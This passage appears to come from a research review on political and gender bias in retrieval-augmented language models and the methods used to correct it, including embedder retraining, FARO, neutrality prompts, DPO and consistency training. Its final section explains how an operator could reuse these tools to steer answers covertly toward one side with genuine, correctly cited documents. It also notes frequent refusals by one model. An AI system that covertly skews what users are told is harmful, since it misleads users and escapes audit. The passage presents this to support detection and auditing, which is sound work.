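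The Pentagon kept closer to the original wording. In a memo of 20 October 2026, it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and gave its buyers sample contract language for enforcing the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Each part of the department can adapt that language to the purchase. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and a civilian agency may therefore have to meet two different descriptions of neutrality.

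## Ways to reduce the skew and what each costs

Developers can try to reduce the skew by changing the embedder, the ranking of the documents, the prompt or the language model. Changing which documents the model receives has brought the bias score close to zero in many tests, with a modest loss of relevance, but it needs tuning for each model and topic. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort and makes answers seem more neutral, but it does little to correct slanted facts. Training the model can reduce the skew more, but in some tests it made the answers much less informative.

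### Retraining the embedder

Kim and colleagues chose to change the embedder because it is much smaller than the language model. Each version took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor. Retraining the language model instead can make its writing worse, and removing documents to balance the corpus loses information.

They used contrastive training, which moves a question's vector closer to some documents and further from others. To find documents on both sides, they searched with the plain question and again with an added instruction, such as to answer with a female name. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the results. Documents about women or with conservative views became the positive examples, and documents about men or with liberal views became the negative ones. For each question q, training minimises

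−log [P / (P + N)],

where P is the sum of exp(cos(q, d)/τ) over the positive documents, N is the same sum over the negative ones, and τ is a constant that sets how much differences in similarity matter.

As an invented example, suppose a question has a similarity of 0.80 to a page about a woman and 0.85 to a page about a man, and τ is 0.05. P / (P + N) is then 27 per cent. If training reverses the two similarities, the fraction rises to 73 per cent and the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.31.

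Too much of this training would produce an embedder that returns pages about women whatever the question. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of holding it back. One was to retrain only the last one to four layers. The other was to retrain the whole embedder and then average its old and new parameters:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_old + λ θ_new.

If λ is 0.3, a parameter that training moved from 2.0 to 3.0 ends up at 2.3. The team used ten settings: five values of λ, four numbers of layers and one version with neither restraint. Combining each setting with two learning rates and three lengths of training produced 60 embedders per task, or 120 in total. On gender, the retrieval bias in validation tests ranged from −0.52 for the original embedder to +1.00, at which every document favours women. Light retraining reversed the skew with very little loss of accuracy on a small set of Wikipedia questions.

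A neutral embedder is usually not the best one, because the language model adds a skew of its own. Setting the system bias to zero in the linear relation between retrieval bias and system bias gives

E = −(L + e) / s.

For Llama 8B, for example, the political documents must average +0.40, which means 70 per cent conservative and 30 per cent liberal if every document takes a side. The formula also shows that this method cannot fully correct some systems. If the system bias with balanced documents (L + e) is −0.50 and the sensitivity s is 0.2, the documents would have to average +2.5 to cancel it, but the scale ends at +1.

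The loss in general search quality was small. Kim and colleagues ran seven standard search tests that score the top result from 0 to 1. The original embedder scored 0.526, the six that balanced the models on gender scored 0.519 to 0.528, and the six that balanced them on politics scored 0.481 to 0.526. The largest drop, about 9 per cent, was for the political embedder for Llama 8B. Most of these tests cover subjects such as medicine and finance, so they are weak evidence of how well a retrained embedder finds documents on politics, where its behaviour changed most.

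Two methods that take less compute did worse. Stretching each question's vector toward the word "female" or "republican" could also balance the answers, but it lowered the search score to between 0.369 and 0.506. Picking at random from the top three or eight documents had no noticeable effect, because most of those documents were on the same side.

The main practical difficulty is choosing the right embedder. On gender, the six models needed almost the same retrieval bias, so one embedder could serve them all fairly well. On politics, Mistral needed +0.53 and Llama 405B only +0.04. With the estimated sensitivity of 1.0, attaching Mistral's embedder to Llama 405B would give a system bias of about

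1.0 × (0.53 − 0.04) = +0.49,

which is as far to the right as the uncorrected system was to the left. A developer who replaces the language model therefore has to test the embedder again, using questions like those that users will ask. Kim and colleagues offer no way to pick the best embedder without such a test, and they corrected gender and politics separately, never both in one embedder.

### Choosing among the documents found

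Zhao and colleagues leave the embedder alone and change which of its results reach the model. Their method, FARO, looks for the selection with the highest total relevance that keeps the predicted system bias R between −0.1 and +0.1. It predicts R from the weights that measure how much each document position influences a given model.

The limit applies to the average over all questions, so the best documents for one question depend on the choices for every other question. To avoid this, FARO replaces the limit with a penalty, λR², and then approximates the curve R² with straight lines of different slopes. On a straight line, each document adds a fixed amount to the penalty, so the program can treat each question separately. A document's score in position p becomes

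relevance − (μ / n) × wₚ × a,

where n is the number of questions, wₚ is the weight of the position, and a is +1 for a conservative or female document and −1 for a liberal or male one. The number μ sets the direction and strength of the correction.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the system with many different mixes of documents and estimate the weight of each position.
2. Collect the 20 most relevant documents for each question.
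3. Choose a value of μ, score every document in every position, and find the best arrangement for each question with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard exact method for assigning items to places.
4. Add up the relevance and the predicted bias over all questions.
5. Repeat for 81 values of μ between −20 and +20, and keep the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is within the limit.

Suppose there are 200 questions, the first position has a weight of 0.4, and μ is −20. The adjustment is then 20/200 × 0.4 = 0.04. A liberal document with a relevance of 0.86 drops to 0.82, and a conservative one with 0.82 rises to 0.86 and takes its place. A liberal document with a relevance of 0.95 would drop to 0.91 and keep its position.

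Zhao and colleagues compared FARO with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a total under fixed limits. Linear programming solves the whole problem at once by allowing fractions of a document and then rounding. These are the results with three documents per question. Relevance is 1 if the system used the three most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 if it used the three least relevant.

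| Model | Task | Bias, ordinary retrieval | Bias, FARO | Relevance, FARO | Bias, linear programming | Relevance, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Politics | −0.24 | −0.06 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Politics | −0.18 | −0.14 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Politics | −0.36 | +0.04 | 0.91 | +0.06 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Politics | −0.47 | +0.05 | 0.81 | No solution | No solution |
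| Llama 3.1 8B | Gender | −0.76 | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.16 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gender | −0.47 | −0.10 | 0.85 | −0.13 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | −0.62 | −0.04 | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Gender | −0.65 | −0.08 | 0.84 | −0.13 | 0.84 |

Across all 24 settings, including those with two and five documents, FARO kept the measured bias within the limit in 17 and linear programming did so in 12. Linear programming found no solution in two settings, but it usually kept slightly more relevance than FARO. It probably pushed the predicted bias up to the limit, so a small prediction error was enough to put the measured bias over it.

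For Llama and Gemma, the correction reduced relevance more on gender than on politics because the collection contained fewer biographies of women. For Qwen, relevance also fell considerably on politics because the model leaned strongly liberal. Even the twentieth document may be quite useful, so a relevance of 0.81 does not mean that the answers were 19 per cent worse. The experiment measured the relevance of the documents but not the quality of full answers, because the model only had to choose between two options.

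Gemma's results are the least convincing. On politics, the predicted bias was already within the limit, so FARO kept the most relevant documents and the liberal skew remained. On gender, Gemma often refused to answer, and Zhao and colleagues give no refusal rates after the correction, so part of the improvement could come from unanswered questions.

Selecting the documents took less than half a second for the roughly 200 questions in each task. Linear programming was faster with fewer than 40 candidates per question, and FARO was faster with more. Estimating the weights takes far longer. For five documents, the researchers tried three levels of bias in each position, which makes 3⁵ = 243 mixes, or 48,600 answers from each model for 200 political questions. FARO also needs every document to be labeled by side, and a balanced total can still include questions whose documents all come from one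 side.

### Asking for neutrality

A developer can also leave the documents as they are and instruct the model to be neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had Americans judge the slant of 24 models, and this instruction made the answers seem less biased. Harrison reports that readers also rated the neutral answers higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model. According to the Polarization Research Lab, perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

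The neutral answers more often contained words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that the American states remain divided. Hall warns that neutrality is "not a panacea", because some matters of fact or principle may be more important than how slanted an answer seems. He also points out that habitual neutrality can favour the status quo.

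*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* tested whether prompting makes a model choose its facts more evenly, which readers' impressions do not show. It used 500 questions from PoliFrameQA, with one article each from the left, centre and right. One prompt only asked for neutrality, while the other explained left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting and asked for balanced coverage.

For Llama 2 7B, the share of slanted facts in the answers fell from 7.9 per cent to 6.7 and 7.0 per cent respectively, and the share of the articles' neutral facts that the answers repeated fell by 1 percentage point. For Qwen 2 7B, the slanted share fell further, from 10.0 per cent to 6.7 and 7.1 per cent, but the share of neutral facts repeated fell by 11.2 and 9.2 points. Only the longer prompt with Qwen made the model repeat fewer slanted facts from all three sides, and those reductions were within the margin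 of error. Much of what readers notice may therefore come from a more careful tone.

Prompting a model to be even-handed can also make it less helpful. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude with the instructions on even-handedness that Anthropic publishes for it. Claude's tone became more consistent between left-wing and right-wing topics, but its answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

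Gerszberg and colleagues found two prompt-based corrections ineffective against gender bias in their hiring test. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), prompts did not remove the link between a person's gender and the emotion that Mistral 7B inferred. After fine-tuning, the link was no longer statistically significant, though it may not have disappeared entirely.

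### Preference training that rewards less slant

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* also tested two kinds of preference training: DPO, and reinforcement learning with a reward model. In each pair of answers, the researchers marked the one that repeated fewer slanted facts as better. They trained both models on these pairs with DPO, and also trained Llama with reinforcement learning. The table gives percentages.

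| Model | Training | Neutral facts repeated | Slanted share of the answer | Left-slanted facts repeated | Centre-slanted facts repeated | Right-slanted facts repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 44.7 | 7.9 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 57.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Reinforcement learning | 40.4 | 6.4 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | 22.8 | 2.6 | 57.4 | 62.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2 7B | None | 54.0 | 10.0 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
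| Qwen 2 7B | DPO | 20.6 | 2.4 | 63.5 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

DPO cut the slanted share of the answers to a third in Llama and a quarter in Qwen. But coverage of neutral facts also fell, by 21.9 points in Llama and 33.4 in Qwen, so a user would have learned much less about the event. The researchers call this failure "say less, say neutral". It is a predictable risk of the training goal, because an empty answer repeats no slanted facts.

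The last three columns are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Two slanted facts make up 10 per cent of a 20-fact answer but 20 per cent of a ten-fact answer. Shorter answers that repeat at least as many slanted facts should have a higher slanted share, but the reported share is much lower. The measures may have covered different answers, or many facts in the answers may have matched nothing in the reference set. Either way, the answers clearly lost neutral facts, and nothing in the table suggests that the models learned to leave out slanted facts in particular.

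### Training for political balance

Phan and colleagues designed their training to avoid unequal treatment of matching requests. For example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam in the same way, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered narrower criticism.

Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses reinforcement learning with two sets of about 500 prompts each. On one set, the model earns a reward for being helpful and loses it for refusing or hedging. On the other set, a judge compares each response with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer written in advance. It gives a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 3, halfway between the two, earns the most. The reward on this second set is

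r = r_balance × r_helpfulness.

The formula multiplies the two terms, so a refusal scores zero however balanced it is. If the formula added them instead, and each ranged from 0 to 1, a perfectly balanced refusal would still score half the maximum.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and used GPT-5.5 to evaluate the result. Its score for consistent tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. The best of the other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4 and 87.6 per cent. This comparison favours the trained model, because the researchers built the training and the test around the same list of manipulation techniques. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, which is more independent, the model rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

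The result is encouraging because balance and helpfulness improved together and the training needed only about 1,000 prompts. However, the two reference answers determine what counts as the middle. If the right-leaning one is more extreme than the left-leaning one, training moves the model to the right, and it still scores as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked for this imbalance, but another language model wrote the reference answers. The topics are mostly American, the tests cover single replies instead of conversations, and neither score measures whether the claims are true.

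Changing the political balance of the original training text is a more distant option. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in that text. They argue that developers should document what their data contains rather than make the two sides equal, because giving every opinion the same space could conflict with human rights. They leave the effect of changing the data to future research.

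### Training against gender stereotypes

Recent work on gender mostly targets stereotypes rather than models' tendency to name more men or invent more women. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 3,953 stereotypes and used a language model to help write a fair counterpart to each. For example, the counterpart to the idea that women lack technical skill is that such skill varies between individuals.

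They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original model unchanged. Training reduces the difference between the model's predictions with a stereotype in the prompt (p) and without it (q). The measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

summed over the possible next tokens x. If the model gives "he" and "she" 50 per cent each without the stereotype, and 80 and 20 per cent with it, D is 0.19. It is zero when the stereotype has no effect. A second term brings the predictions closer to those the model makes with the fair counterpart, because its predictions without any stereotype may already be skewed. When the model is in use, the adapter switches on only for prompts that resemble a stereotype in the collection, which limits the side effects on other tasks.

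The table compares the method with two of the five alternatives on Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The bias scores come from BBQ questions whose right answer is "unknown", and the accuracy scores come from BBQ questions that contain the answer. The stereotype column shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 is ideal. The last column shows how often the model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than a meaningless one.

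| Method | Bias (ideal 0) | Accuracy | Stereotyped sentence preferred | Meaningful sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.59 | 89.4% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| GenderAlign | −0.49 | 62.1% | 60.6% | 91.6% |
| BiasEdit | −0.92 | 74.4% | 53.3% | 74.6% |
| Acmite | −0.46 | 90.1% | 55.6% | 93.5% |

BiasEdit came closest to the unbiased score of 50 on the sentence pairs, but the model became much worse at distinguishing meaningful sentences from meaningless ones. GenderAlign nearly removed the measured bias in BBQ answers, but accuracy fell by 27 points. Acmite avoided losses this large, although its accuracy on the "unknown" questions fell from 92.4 to 89.5 per cent. It also reduced bias only modestly, as the model still preferred the stereotype more than half the time.

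The kind of training also matters. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on describing workers with at least one word for assertiveness and one for care. Supervised fine-tuning on 750 examples succeeded where preference training failed, perhaps because each example shows the whole pattern, whereas a preference pair shows only which of two answers is better. Training took only about three hours per run and updated less than 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. But the examples came from 18 sentence templates, so success on this task is weak evidence of less bias in ordinary writing.

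### Hidden and deliberate skew

A correction can improve a score while leaving the underlying skew in place. Without any correction, Qwen3 4B scored 0.14 on the "unknown" BBQ questions, which is practically unbiased, so a developer who used only BBQ would have found nothing to correct. Yet the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57.5 per cent of the pairs in the other test. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that fine-tuning taught models to correct a bias once it had been identified but did not make them unlearn it. This fits the evidence that a model's internal associations can differ from its visible answers.

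Corrections through retrieval only hide a model's skew, because they work by offsetting it with documents that lean the other way. Llama 8B still has a political bias score of −0.85 when it answers without documents. That leaning can return if a user switches off the search or if the corpus has nothing useful on a question. Developers who rely on such a correction need to test the system with and without documents, and count refusals in both cases.

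The same tools can also create a skew. The first stage of Zhao and colleagues' method injects a chosen amount of bias into the retrieved documents, which they needed for their measurements. An operator would only have to change the target from zero to another number to favour one side. Kim and colleagues trained embedders that lean far to one side in under two hours each. In Political Consistency Training, rewarding a score of 5 instead of 3 would produce a right-leaning model. Phan and colleagues cite earlier work in which light fine-tuning moved models to arbitrary points on the political spectrum.

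With two documents per question, FARO moved Llama's political bias from −0.26 to −0.04 and kept 98 per cent of the relevance on its scale. An operator with an equally well-stocked collection could probably move the answers a similar distance away from neutral, with a similar loss of relevance. This could be hard for users to notice, because every document would be genuine and on topic, and each answer could cite its source correctly. An outside auditor would have to ask the system many questions and compare the documents it retrieved with those it left out, which requires access to the corpus.
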